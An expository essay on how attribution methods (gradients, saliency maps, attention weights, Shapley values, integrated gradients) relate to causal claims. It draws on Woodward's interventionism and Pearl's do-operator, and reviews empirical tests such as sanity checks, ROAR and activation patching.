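# From feature attribution to causal claims about what a model computes

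## What an attribution score says and what a causal claim needs

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining what a machine-learning model does with a particular input. For example, if a bank's model uses a loan application to estimate the probability of default, an attribution method gives each entry on the form a number for how much it contributed to that probability. Researchers first applied these methods to inputs such as form entries, pixels and words. Over the past decade, they have extended them to the internal components of neural networks and, more recently, to the reasoning that language models write before they answer.

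People tend to read attribution scores causally. They conclude that a bank's model turned an applicant down because of the postcode, or that a language model answered "Paris" because of one particular component. Some of these readings are correct. To tell which, we need to know how the method computed the score, and we need a definite meaning for "because", which philosophers and statisticians have spent several decades working out.

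### Attribution scores

Sarpong and Commey (2026) give the general form of feature attribution in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. A model f takes a list of inputs x = (x₁, …, x_d) and returns one number, f(x). For a classifier with many possible answers, f(x) is the score of one of them. An attribution method takes f and x and returns d numbers, one per input, which divide the credit or blame for f(x) among the inputs.

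The simplest attribution score is the gradient. For each input it is the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes as xᵢ changes slightly while the other inputs stay fixed. Take f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + x₁x₂ at the point (2, 4), where the output is 14. The derivative is 3 + x₂ = 7 with respect to x₁ and x₁ = 2 with respect to x₂, so increasing x₁ by 0.01 raises the output by 0.07, and increasing x₂ by the same amount raises it by 0.02. A neural network's gradient takes little computation, because one backward pass of the algorithm used to train the network gives the derivatives for every input.

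A gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the current input. The function y = min(x, 1) rises with x until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. At x = 3 its gradient is zero, but setting x to 0 would lower y from 1 to 0. Many attribution methods therefore compare the actual input with a baseline x′ and divide the difference f(x) − f(x′) among the input's features. Shapley values and integrated gradients are the best known of these methods. Their results depend heavily on the baseline. In the example, x = 3 gets a credit of 1 against a baseline of 0 and no credit against a baseline of 2. Sarpong and Commey list the usual candidates (all zeros, the population average, samples from the training data, a blurred copy of the image) and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. In practice, these assumptions lead to different results. Sarpong and Commey report that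 Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

### The parts of a transformer

Attribution inside a language model usually means attribution inside a transformer, the network design most current language models use. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer, from first to last, adds to the vector at each token's position, and researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier tokens, reads information from their positions, and adds the weighted mixture to the stream. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time, passing the vector through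 simple units called neurons and adding the result back. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary, which determine the probabilities of the next token.

A component's activations are the numbers it produces on a given input. Every component adds its output to a shared stream, so a head in an early layer can influence the logits both directly and through any later head or MLP layer that takes input from the stream.

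Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also train sparse autoencoders. These are auxiliary networks that represent an activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept. They call these directions features, although the older literature uses the same word for an input variable such as income.

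### Interventionism

A falling barometer reading predicts a storm very well but does not cause it, because a drop in air pressure causes both. An account of causation has to distinguish causes from things that only predict an effect. The account that has shaped most work on neural networks is interventionism, which the philosopher James Woodward has developed since the 1990s.

Its root idea is that changing a cause is a way to change its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* traces this idea through earlier philosophers, who held that A causes B if a free agent could bring about B by bringing about A. But the agent's freedom isn't enough, because how the change is made also matters. An experimenter might watch the air pressure and freely choose to turn a barometer's dial to match it. The dial would still be correlated with storms without causing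 them. Or a doctor might freely hand out an inert drug, and patients might recover because somebody treated them, not because of the drug itself.

*Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (Woodward, 1997) replaces free action with conditions on the process that makes the change. Suppose we want to know whether X causes Y, and some process I changes X. I counts as an intervention if (1) the change in X is entirely due to I; (2) I affects Y only through X, if at all, and leaves Y's other causes and how they work unchanged; and (3) I is not correlated with those other causes. The inert drug fails the second condition because handing it out affects recovery by a route other than the drug itself, and the pressure-watching experimenter fails the third. X then causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or the probabilities of its values.

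These conditions are stated in causal terms, so they cannot reduce causation to something more basic. Woodward grants this but denies that it makes the account useless. We can check whether I is an intervention without already knowing whether X causes Y, though we need other causal knowledge, about I and about the other causes of Y. We therefore test some causal claims by assuming others, as experimenters already do. Woodward later suggests, in *Methodology, Ontology, and Interventionism* (2014), that disputes over what causation ultimately is can often be recast as proposals about method, and machine-learning researchers have largely read his account as such a proposal.

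On the interventionist account, an absence can also be a cause. A gardener's failure to water a plant causes its death, because watering would have kept it alive. Theories that require causes to transfer energy or momentum to their effects rule this out. The interventionist view is convenient for neural networks, since a component can matter by being inactive or by suppressing another component that would otherwise have been active.

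A causal claim in this sense relates variables, each of which can take at least two values. The size of an effect is the value of Y when an intervention sets X to x, minus its value when an intervention sets X to x′, in some background circumstances. Without the second value, the claim is incomplete. For example, whether 10 milligrams of a drug lowered someone's blood pressure depends on whether the alternative was no drug or 20 milligrams. The choice of variables matters just as much. Total cholesterol is measurable, but one can raise it by raising LDL cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, or HDL cholesterol, which does not, so setting the total to a given value has no single effect on heart disease. Whether a cause is direct also depends on the chosen variables. X is a direct cause of Y if changing X changes Y while separate interventions keep every other variable in the system fixed.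 If a variable that lies between X and Y is added to the system, X may become an indirect cause.

Woodward's other requirement is invariance. A generalisation that explains something must continue to hold when someone intervenes on the conditions it mentions. His example of one that fails is "All the coins in my pocket are dimes". It may be true, and would stay true through any change in the weather, but putting a penny in the pocket would make it false. Invariance comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* uses the example of Hooke's law, F = −kX, which relates the force of a spring to how far it is stretched. The law correctly gives the effect of many stretches but fails when the spring breaks. It still describes a causal relation, though only within a limited range.

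Findings about neural networks tend to hold only over a limited range of conditions, as Hooke's law does. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which disabling a set of components suppressed a behaviour on the test prompts, but the same set proved brittle when the kind of prompt changed. The first result was still causal evidence, but over a narrower range than its wording suggested.

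### Setting a variable and observing it

The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalized the idea of an intervention. A structural causal model is a list of equations, one for each variable, of the form Xᵢ = Fᵢ(Paᵢ, Uᵢ). Paᵢ, the "parents", are the direct causes of Xᵢ that the model includes, and Uᵢ stands for the influences on Xᵢ that it leaves out. Each equation represents a separate mechanism that can be changed without changing the other mechanisms. To make an intervention, written do(X = x), we replace the equation for X with X = x and solve the model with the other equations unchanged.

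The do-notation distinguishes setting a variable to a value from observing that value, which ordinary probability notation does not. P(storm | reading = low) is the probability of a storm on days when the barometer reads low, and it is high. P(storm | do(reading = low)) is the probability of a storm when someone forces the needle down. It equals the overall probability of a storm, because the forced reading no longer depends on air pressure.

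Observation can leave the causal structure open even when the data are unlimited. Suppose that

Y = 2X + U and Z = X + 3Y + V.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = 7X + W, where W = 3U + V. The pair (Y = 2X + U, Z = 7X + W) has the same solutions as the original pair, so it fits every observation of X, Y and Z equally well. But if the equations are read causally, an intervention that raises Y by one unit raises Z by three in the first system and leaves Z unchanged in the second, where Y does not appear in the equation for Z. Deciding between the two systems requires changing Y, or an assumption that substitutes for doing so.

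Pearl sorts causal questions into a ladder of three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support claims on the next. Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to a language model that refuses some requests. On the first rung, a researcher finds that activations in a certain layer predict refusal. The layer may still play no part in producing refusal, since earlier layers might encode something else that affects both. On the second rung, the researcher overwrites those activations and the rate of refusal changes. This shows that the intervention affects refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the model has only one refusal mechanism or that the edit will work on new kinds of attack. On the third rung, the researcher takes a single case where the model complied with a harmful request and asks what change in activations would have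 made it refuse.

A researcher can test a fully specified edit by running the same prompt again with the edit in place, because the prompt and the model's parameters remain available. Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for such edits. Testing is harder when the counterfactual is stated in human terms, such as what the model would have done had it represented the request as fiction. A researcher can't run that test without knowing which activations to change, and to what.

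### Total, direct and indirect effects

When X influences Y by more than one route, "the effect of X" is ambiguous. Let Z = 2X and Y = 3Z − 6X. Raising X by one unit raises Z by two, which adds six to Y, while the direct route subtracts six. The total effect is zero, so changing X and letting Z respond never changes Y. The direct effect, measured by changing X while holding Z fixed, is −6, and the indirect effect through Z is +6. Someone who tested only the total effect would conclude that X is irrelevant to Y, which is right if "cause" means having a nonzero total effect.

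Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, carry these distinctions over to neural networks. They treat a network's computation as a causal graph that runs from the input to the output, with every internal component as a possible mediator, a variable through which some of the effect passes. For a mediator z that normally takes the value z₁ on input x, and an output measure m, they define the indirect effect as

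IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)),

the measure on a normal run minus the measure on a run in which the researcher has set z to another value, z₂. If z₂ is the value that z takes on a different input, this isolates the part of the difference between the two inputs that travels through z. If z₂ is zero, the formula compares the component's normal activity with its silence, which is another contrast.

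### Ablation and activation patching

Most causal experiments on networks use one of two closely related operations. One of them, activation patching, replaces an activation from one run with an activation from another. Suppose we want to find where a model keeps track of whether a subject is singular or plural. Given "The keys", the model assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is" as the next word, and given "The key", it does the reverse. A natural measure is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".

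1. Run the model on the source prompt, "The keys", and store the activation of one component at one token position.
2. Run the model on the base prompt, "The key", and record the measure.
3. Run the base prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen component, overwrite its activation with the stored one, and let everything downstream compute from the new value in the usual way.
4. Compare the measure in steps 2 and 3.

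If the measure is −3 on the base prompt and +4 on the source prompt, and patching this one component raises it to +0.5, then the patch closes half of the gap.

Ablation removes a component's contribution rather than substituting a specific alternative. The researcher overwrites the component's activation with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input, and measures the resulting drop in performance. The last option is the same as patching.

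A patch can test either sufficiency or necessity, depending on its direction. Suppose a model shows some behaviour on one prompt but not on a similar one. Copying a component's activation from the first run into the second tests sufficiency, which means that this value is enough to restore the behaviour with everything else left as it was. Copying from the second run into the first tests necessity, which means that the behaviour disappears without the original value. The two tests can disagree. For example, suppose a and b in a toy circuit both equal 1 in the run with the behaviour and 0 in the run without it. If the output needs both, restoring a alone does not bring the behaviour back, but removing a alone eliminates it, so a is necessary but not sufficient. If the output needs only one of them, no matter which, restoring a brings the behaviour back and removing a does not eliminate it,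 so a is sufficient but not necessary. Joshi and colleagues credit Heimersheim and Nanda with urging researchers to test for both.

Geneticists know the pattern in the second circuit well. One group of genes produces a trait, and if an experimenter disables it, a previously inactive group switches on and produces the trait instead. Disabling the first group alone therefore doesn't reveal its role. The experimenter has to keep the other group inactive while varying the first, which takes two interventions at once.

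A smaller example shows that a network can contain information it doesn't use. Two hidden units both copy the input (h1 = x and h2 = x), but the output depends only on the first (y = h1). The base input is 5 and the source input is 9.

| Run | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, x = 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Source, x = 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Base, with h1 patched from the source | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| Base, with h2 patched from the source | 5 | 9 | 5 |

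Anyone can read x off either unit without error, and across inputs both units correlate perfectly with the output, so observation alone can't distinguish them. Patching can, in two runs. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) makes the same point about probing, the practice of training a separate classifier to predict some property from a network's activations. If someone throws block letters that spell a word into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but that would be no reason to think that the pond represents it. A probe would succeed equally well on h1 and h2. A gradient does distinguish them, since the derivative of y is 1 with respect to h1 and 0 with respect to h2, which agrees with the patches. An attribution score and an intervention give the same answer in a network this simple, and the difficulties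 start when the function between component and output is nonlinear.

### The model and the world

Suppose a network forecasts storms and a barometer reading is one of its inputs. Entering a lower reading raises the forecast probability of a storm, so the reading is a cause of the forecast, in Woodward's full sense, but it does not cause the storm. When an attribution score is right about anything causal, it is normally right about what changes the model's output, not what changes the outcome in the world. It is just as easy to make the reverse error and assume that something without a score has no effect on the outcome. Air pressure does produce storms, but it gets no attribution score if it is not among the inputs.

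Sarpong and Commey write that most attribution methods, including gradients, compute associational quantities, which become causal only under assumptions about the process that generated the data. This is right for claims about the world but too strong for claims about the model, because a gradient is the exact derivative of the model's output as someone changes the input, whatever process generated the data.

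People who use loan models also care about an intermediate case. An applicant who gets a better-paid job will, after a while, have more savings and fewer missed payments, and the model may take all three as inputs. Changing only the income field gives a different prediction from raising the person's income, waiting for the effects on savings and payments, and then running the model. The second prediction is also an output of the model, but finding it requires a causal model of the applicant's finances, which the network does not supply.

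### What a network makes easy, and what stays hard

For questions about the model itself, a neural network is close to an ideal experimental subject. It consists of equations, each of which computes one quantity from earlier ones, and a researcher can replace any of them with a constant and leave the rest untouched. This replacement is exactly what Pearl's do-operator describes. Woodward's conditions, which are hard to meet in medical experiments, hold almost automatically, because overwriting a number in memory has no placebo effect. By contrast, the moon's gravity causes the tides, but any real process that shifted the moon by moving another massive body would probably also disturb the tides through that body's own gravity. A researcher can also run the same input through a network any number of times, with a different edit each time.

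Even with full access to a model, a researcher must choose which experiment to run, including what value to substitute for a component's output. Suppose that output varies between 10 and 11, with an average of 10.5. Setting it to zero removes whatever distinction it carries, but also removes a constant on which later layers may depend, so the damage is weak evidence about the component's role in the task. Substituting its average, or its value on a related prompt, keeps the network nearer to states that occur in normal use. The contrast between prompts must also suit the question. Swapping "The keys" for "The key" changes number and keeps nearly everything else the same, so a component that handles singular and plural nouns alike will show no effect.

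The other choice is which variables to test. Mueller and colleagues survey the options: whole layers, attention heads, single neurons, groups of neurons, and directions that don't align with any single neuron. Neurons are already defined by the network, and a researcher can in principle test them one by one. Directions may match human concepts better, but finding them takes an extra tool, such as a classifier or a sparse autoencoder, which has its own assumptions. The two-unit network above shows why the choice matters. We can describe it by the sum s = h1 + h2 and the difference d = h1 − h2, which carry the same information as the two units, so that y = (s + d)/2. The sum s is 10 on the base input and 18 on the source input, while d is 0 on both. Patching s moves the output from 5 to 9, the full effect, just as patching h1 did. Patching d doesn't change the output, even though d is a cause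 of y, because d has the same value on both inputs.

So the sum passes the test as well as h1 does, even though one of its two terms, h2, has no effect on the output. Another experiment distinguishes the sum from h1. If we leave h1 at 5 and set h2 to 13, the sum is 18, as before, but the output stays at 5. As with total cholesterol, the effect of changing the sum depends on which part changes.

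## Saliency maps and attention weights: the first tests

A saliency map, or heatmap, scores each pixel of an image by how much it contributed to a classifier's answer and displays the scores as colours. If a classifier labels a photograph "dog" and the map highlights the dog, most viewers conclude that the classifier recognised the dog. For text classifiers, people coloured words by their attention weights. Around 2018 and 2019, several groups began to test both methods. Most of the models they used are now obsolete, but researchers still use some of the tests.

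### The horse classifier

An early success came from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local patterns in several regions of the image and passes the summary to a linear model. On horses, the network had an average precision of 81.6% and the older classifier 80.5%, so the test scores gave no reason to think they worked differently.

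Lapuschkin and colleagues computed the heatmaps by layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output score and works backwards, dividing each unit's share among its inputs until every pixel has a share. The pixels' shares add up to the output score. On one photograph, the network's heatmap marked the horse and its rider, while the other classifier's marked a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the dataset had such a tag. The images came from an automated crawl of the photo-sharing site Flickr, and according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the organisers nor the participants had noticed the tags for many years.

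The tag was so far only a suspected cause, so Lapuschkin and colleagues tested it by editing the images. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier detected a horse. Removing the tag left the neural network's output virtually unchanged. The tag was therefore necessary for the Fisher vector classifier's answer on the horse photograph and sufficient for its answer on the car picture. Each edit changed one patch of pixels and left the classifier itself alone, which comes close to Woodward's ideal of an intervention.

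The finding is limited because the published edits involve a handful of images and most horse photographs have no tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heatmaps of all the horse images by similarity, they found four patterns: a horse with a rider; hurdles and other riding equipment; a tag in upright images; and a tag in wide images. Grouping heatmaps also exposed a shortcut in the neural network that nobody had spotted by looking at them one at a time. The network identified aeroplanes partly by the padding that made the images square, because this padding was mostly plain blue around aeroplanes. Changing how the padding was made strongly affected the output.

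### Scrambling the weights

In the horse case, the map suggested an edit, and making that edit settled the question. Many users of saliency maps don't test them this way. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, asked whether the maps depended on the trained model at all.

They first replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet dataset, with random numbers, working from the output back to the input in 17 stages. At each stage they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact, and repeated the tests on small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits and clothing.

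The plain gradient map passed because it changed substantially. So did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to make a coarse map of important regions. Guided Backprop barely changed, even when no learned weights remained. It computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero whenever the backward pass goes through a ReLU, a unit that outputs zero for negative inputs. Guided GradCAM, the product of Guided Backprop and GradCAM, also barely changed.

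In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks on them until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Gradient and GradCAM maps again differed from those of networks trained on the true labels, while Guided Backprop still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

A trained network and a random one give different outputs for the same image. If both have the same saliency map, the map cannot account for the difference, and a viewer could not tell which network it came from. In a medical example from Adebayo and colleagues, someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, retrains the model and gets the same explanation as before. That explanation cannot be about how scans relate to diagnoses.

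Such maps can still look convincing because they resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that needs no model or training. Adebayo and colleagues explained this resemblance using a network with one convolutional filter followed by ReLUs. The gradient at each pixel depends on which nearby units are active. The activation pattern is the same throughout a uniform patch of the image, so the gradient is constant there. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random.

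Integrated gradients and the simpler product of gradient and input had mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several stages of randomisation, but the signs of the scores were scrambled, and the rank correlation with the original signed scores dropped to about zero almost at once. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input. For example, if a picture shows a white digit on a black background and black is coded as zero, the background scores zero whatever the weights are. Displaying only the size of the scores, as is common, hides the scrambled signs, so the map may look like a sensible explanation even when the network has learned nothing.

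Passing these tests is weak evidence for a map, because random noise generated with the weights as its seed would also pass. Whether a method fails also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backprop marked the object that mattered to each network, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. In a photograph of a single bird, almost any method will mark the bird, so we learn little about the model from a map that does so. The randomisation test remains a routine check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier and reported low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation.

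### Removing pixels and retraining

A more direct way to test a map is to delete the pixels it ranks highest and see how far the classifier's accuracy falls. But accuracy may also fall because an image with deleted pixels looks unlike anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained a new network on images altered in the same way, it reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information, and most of the original drop came from the images' unfamiliar appearance.

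Their test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), builds on this comparison. For each attribution method, they ranked the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour, and trained five networks from scratch on the modified training images. If the ranking is good, the replaced pixels are the informative ones, so accuracy should be low. The results for Birdsnap, a dataset of bird species, were typical. With intact images, the network's accuracy was 66.65%.

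| How the 90% of pixels to remove were ranked | Accuracy after retraining (%) |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 60.30 |
| Guided Backprop | 59.76 |
| Gradient | 56.08 |
| Edge filter, no model | 44.33 |
| At random | 38.12 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on gradients | 12.40 |
| VarGrad, on gradients | 9.23 |

The three basic methods did worse than chance. The two methods that did far better both compute gradients for 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients, and VarGrad takes the gradients' variance.

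One objection to ROAR is that the retrained network is not the one the map was meant to explain. Suppose two pixels always have the same value and a classifier uses only the first. A correct map marks the first pixel, but if that pixel is removed, the retrained network learns to use the second. Accuracy does not fall, so the correct map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ and that redundant inputs can hide an effect. They reply that when accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model, and that removing pixels in steps should reveal a sharp drop once no redundant copies remain. The first part of this reply is too generous to ROAR, because a pixel can be informative about the label without the original model using it. *GANMEX* (2020), which proposes a different attribution method, more accurately describes ROAR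 as an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset.

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. If the pixels removed using a saliency map form the shape of a bird, the network can still use that shape to identify the bird.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) provides the strongest evidence against using ROAR to rank explanations. Its example has two pixels, each black or white at random, and a label equal to the value of the first. An accurate map marks whichever pixel the model uses, which may be the second. A map that always ranks the first pixel higher contains no information about the model, yet it gets the best possible ROAR score, because removing the first pixel always removes all information about the label.

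Real images show a similar effect. Song and colleagues found that applying a Gaussian blur to a map improved its ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across datasets, methods and removal rates, although blurring uses only the map and so cannot add information about the model. The blur also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons for ROAD, a later version of the test designed to remove some of its biases. The test favours solid patches over scattered pixels. On another set of bird photographs, retrained accuracy was 62% after removing a random 90% of pixels, but 5% after removing a single random rectangle of the same area. This may also partly explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which, as Hooker and colleagues noticed, tend to remove whole objects where the other methods remove scattered pixels. Researchers still use ROAR widely, but a good score is evidence about where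 the information is in the dataset's images, and only indirectly about what a given network does with it.

### Attention weights

Before transformers became standard, many text classifiers were recurrent networks with a single attention layer. A typical recurrent network, the bidirectional LSTM, reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector hₜ at each position t. The attention layer assigns each position a positive weight αₜ, with the weights summing to one, and the classifier predicts from the weighted average Σαₜhₜ. The words with the largest weights therefore seem to be the reasons for the prediction.

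Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this reading on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They first compared attention with other measures of word importance using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDb film reviews, attention had an average correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with the effect of deleting each word. On newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball, the correlation with gradients was only about 0.1. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. They think the likely reason is that an LSTM's vector at the word "waste" can hold information from the entire review, so the weight on that position can also apply to information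 from other words.

Next they changed the attention weights, keeping the vectors hₜ and the output layer fixed. For each text they shuffled the weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the original ones that changed the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed 0.69. They often found alternatives near that maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights were concentrated on "waste" and the alternative ones on "was". The model's output was 0.01 with both sets, where 0 means certainly negative, and shuffling the weights changed it by a median of 0.006. The main exception was a task of detecting diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. When a summary indicated diabetes,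 usually through a few telltale words, moving the weights changed the prediction.

Both experiments intervene on the weights, but they support different conclusions. The shuffling shows that for some texts it hardly matters which position gets which weight, so the popular reading of attention is wrong for those texts. The search shows only that some other set of weights leads to the same output, which is compatible with the weights being causes. A total of 7 can come from 3 + 4 or from 5 + 2, and in both cases changing either number alone would change the total.

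### What counts as a fair alternative

Within months, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that attention might provide an explanation without providing the only one. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights to match a single output number, and it was not surprising that it succeeded. They also objected that a trained layer computes attention weights from the text, whereas Jain and Wallace had set the weights separately for each text without showing that any trained model would produce them.

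Whether this second objection succeeds depends on the question. Overriding the layer that computes the attention weights is the right intervention for testing whether the output depends on them. But to show that a model could make the same predictions while attending to other words, we need an actual model that does so. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second network to match the first network's predictions while differing from it in attention. On four datasets, it matched the original's accuracy with an average attention divergence between 0.41 and 0.51. Alternatives therefore exist, but they are less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace found for each text separately.

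Wiegreffe and Pinter also ran three checks on what the weights contribute:

- They fixed all the weights to be equal. On news articles, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. On diabetes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Where equal weights do as well, they wrote, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".
- They trained eight models from different random starting points. For summaries without diabetes, the attention weights varied widely from one ordinary model to the next, so very different weights on those texts are less remarkable than they first seem.
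- They gave the weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On IMDb it scored 0.905 with the LSTM's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a strongly divergent adversary.

They correctly concluded from the last check that trained attention captures something real about which words matter. The check shows that the weights are a good guide to the task, but not that the LSTM's own prediction depended on the words with high weights. A quantity can be informative without being used, like the spare copy of the input in the two-unit network of the previous section.

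Part of the dispute was over what "explanation" means. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish plausible explanations, which a person would find reasonable, from faithful ones, which describe what the model did. Only faithful explanations make causal claims about the model. Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that attention can still provide plausible explanations, but concede that their own adversarially trained models should make anyone who wants faithful ones cautious.

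Later work raised some doubts about the trained adversary. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argued that forcing the adversary to repeat the original model's mistakes pushes it towards similar attention, which limits the search for alternatives. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reported that the method failed to produce different attention on question answering and sentence inference. These results are for recurrent networks with one attention layer. In today's transformers, a head's weights do not show whether later layers use what the head reads, so researchers have to patch or ablate the head's output to find out.

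### Dead salmons

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain whose signal seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same kind of problem. It uses "dead salmon" only for cases where someone runs a complete analysis on a system known to lack the relevant mechanism and still gets an explanation.

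The scrambled image classifiers are one example. Other researchers have found that probes recover information from randomised embeddings and that sparse autoencoders find seemingly meaningful features in random transformers. They have also found that causal methods, including searching for circuits and fitting alignment maps between a network and an algorithm, can succeed on random networks.

The paper also reports experiments with probes, one set of which used BERT, an early transformer, and 1,000 film-review sentences. Probes trained on the activations of any layer predicted a review's sentiment much better than guessing. But so did probes on 20 copies of BERT with random weights, and by the paper's test no layer of the trained model was distinguishable from these copies. This can happen because random weights scramble the words of a sentence without necessarily erasing them, and a probe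 can learn for itself which words are positive. When the task was to identify parts of speech, the middle layers of the trained model beat the random copies, though by a smaller margin than they beat a simple baseline.

The negative result on sentiment is weaker than it looks because the test used only 20 random networks. It computes p = (1 + k)/(B + 1), where B is the number of random networks and k is how many of them do at least as well as the trained one. With B = 20, p can't go below 1/21, or about 0.048. If even one random network does at least as well as the trained model, p rises to 0.095, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The test could easily miss a real but modest difference, and the trained model's advantage did grow in the later layers.

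A comparison with random networks tests whether an explanation depends on training, not whether the explanation is true. A gradient computed on a random network is a correct gradient of that network, but if training made no difference to a result, the result is not evidence of something learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the removal of such artefacts a low bar. More broadly, it proposes treating an explanation as a simplified model of the network and a statistical estimate. Researchers should state in advance which questions the explanation must answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. The best explanation is the one with the lowest average error over those questions. For the horse classifier, "it detects horses by the copyright tag" becomes a set of predictions about what happens when someone adds or removes a tag in any photograph from the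 dataset. A few edited pictures are a small sample of those cases, so a proper report would give an error rate with a margin of uncertainty.

More data will not always single out one explanation. The paper calls a task identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest error, and it argues that many common interpretability tasks are not identifiable. Attribution and probing often fail because several explanations fit the same observations. Causal methods have a different problem. Anyone with the model can measure the effect of a given patch, but the measurement doesn't settle whether the patched component is where the model does the task if another pathway could produce the same output alone. For that case, the paper recommends more targeted interventions.

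## Shapley values and integrated gradients tested against what the model does

When a classifier's score drops after someone deletes the highest-ranked pixels, the ranking may be right, or the classifier may be responding to an unnatural image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, reported that no empirical test they could think of separated the faults of an attribution method from those of the model or the altered data. They therefore listed properties that any reasonable score should have and looked for a method that had them all, which led them to integrated gradients. Lundberg and Lee (2017) argued similarly for Shapley values in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. People often trust these two methods more than plain gradients because of their mathematical guarantees, but a guarantee about how scores add up may be little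 help in predicting what happens when someone changes an input.

### Two ways to divide a difference

To divide the difference f(x) − f(x′), integrated gradients moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line and accumulates the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In practice, approximating the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient computations. In the earlier example of min(x, 1), the method gives x a credit of 1 because the path from 0 to 3 includes the part where the function rises.

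Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are "present". We add the features one at a time in some order, credit each with the change in v that it brings, and average over all possible orders. For n features, this gives

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

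where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. In the simplest version, an absent feature takes its baseline value. SHAP, the framework and software that Lundberg and Lee introduced, averages over a distribution of values instead.

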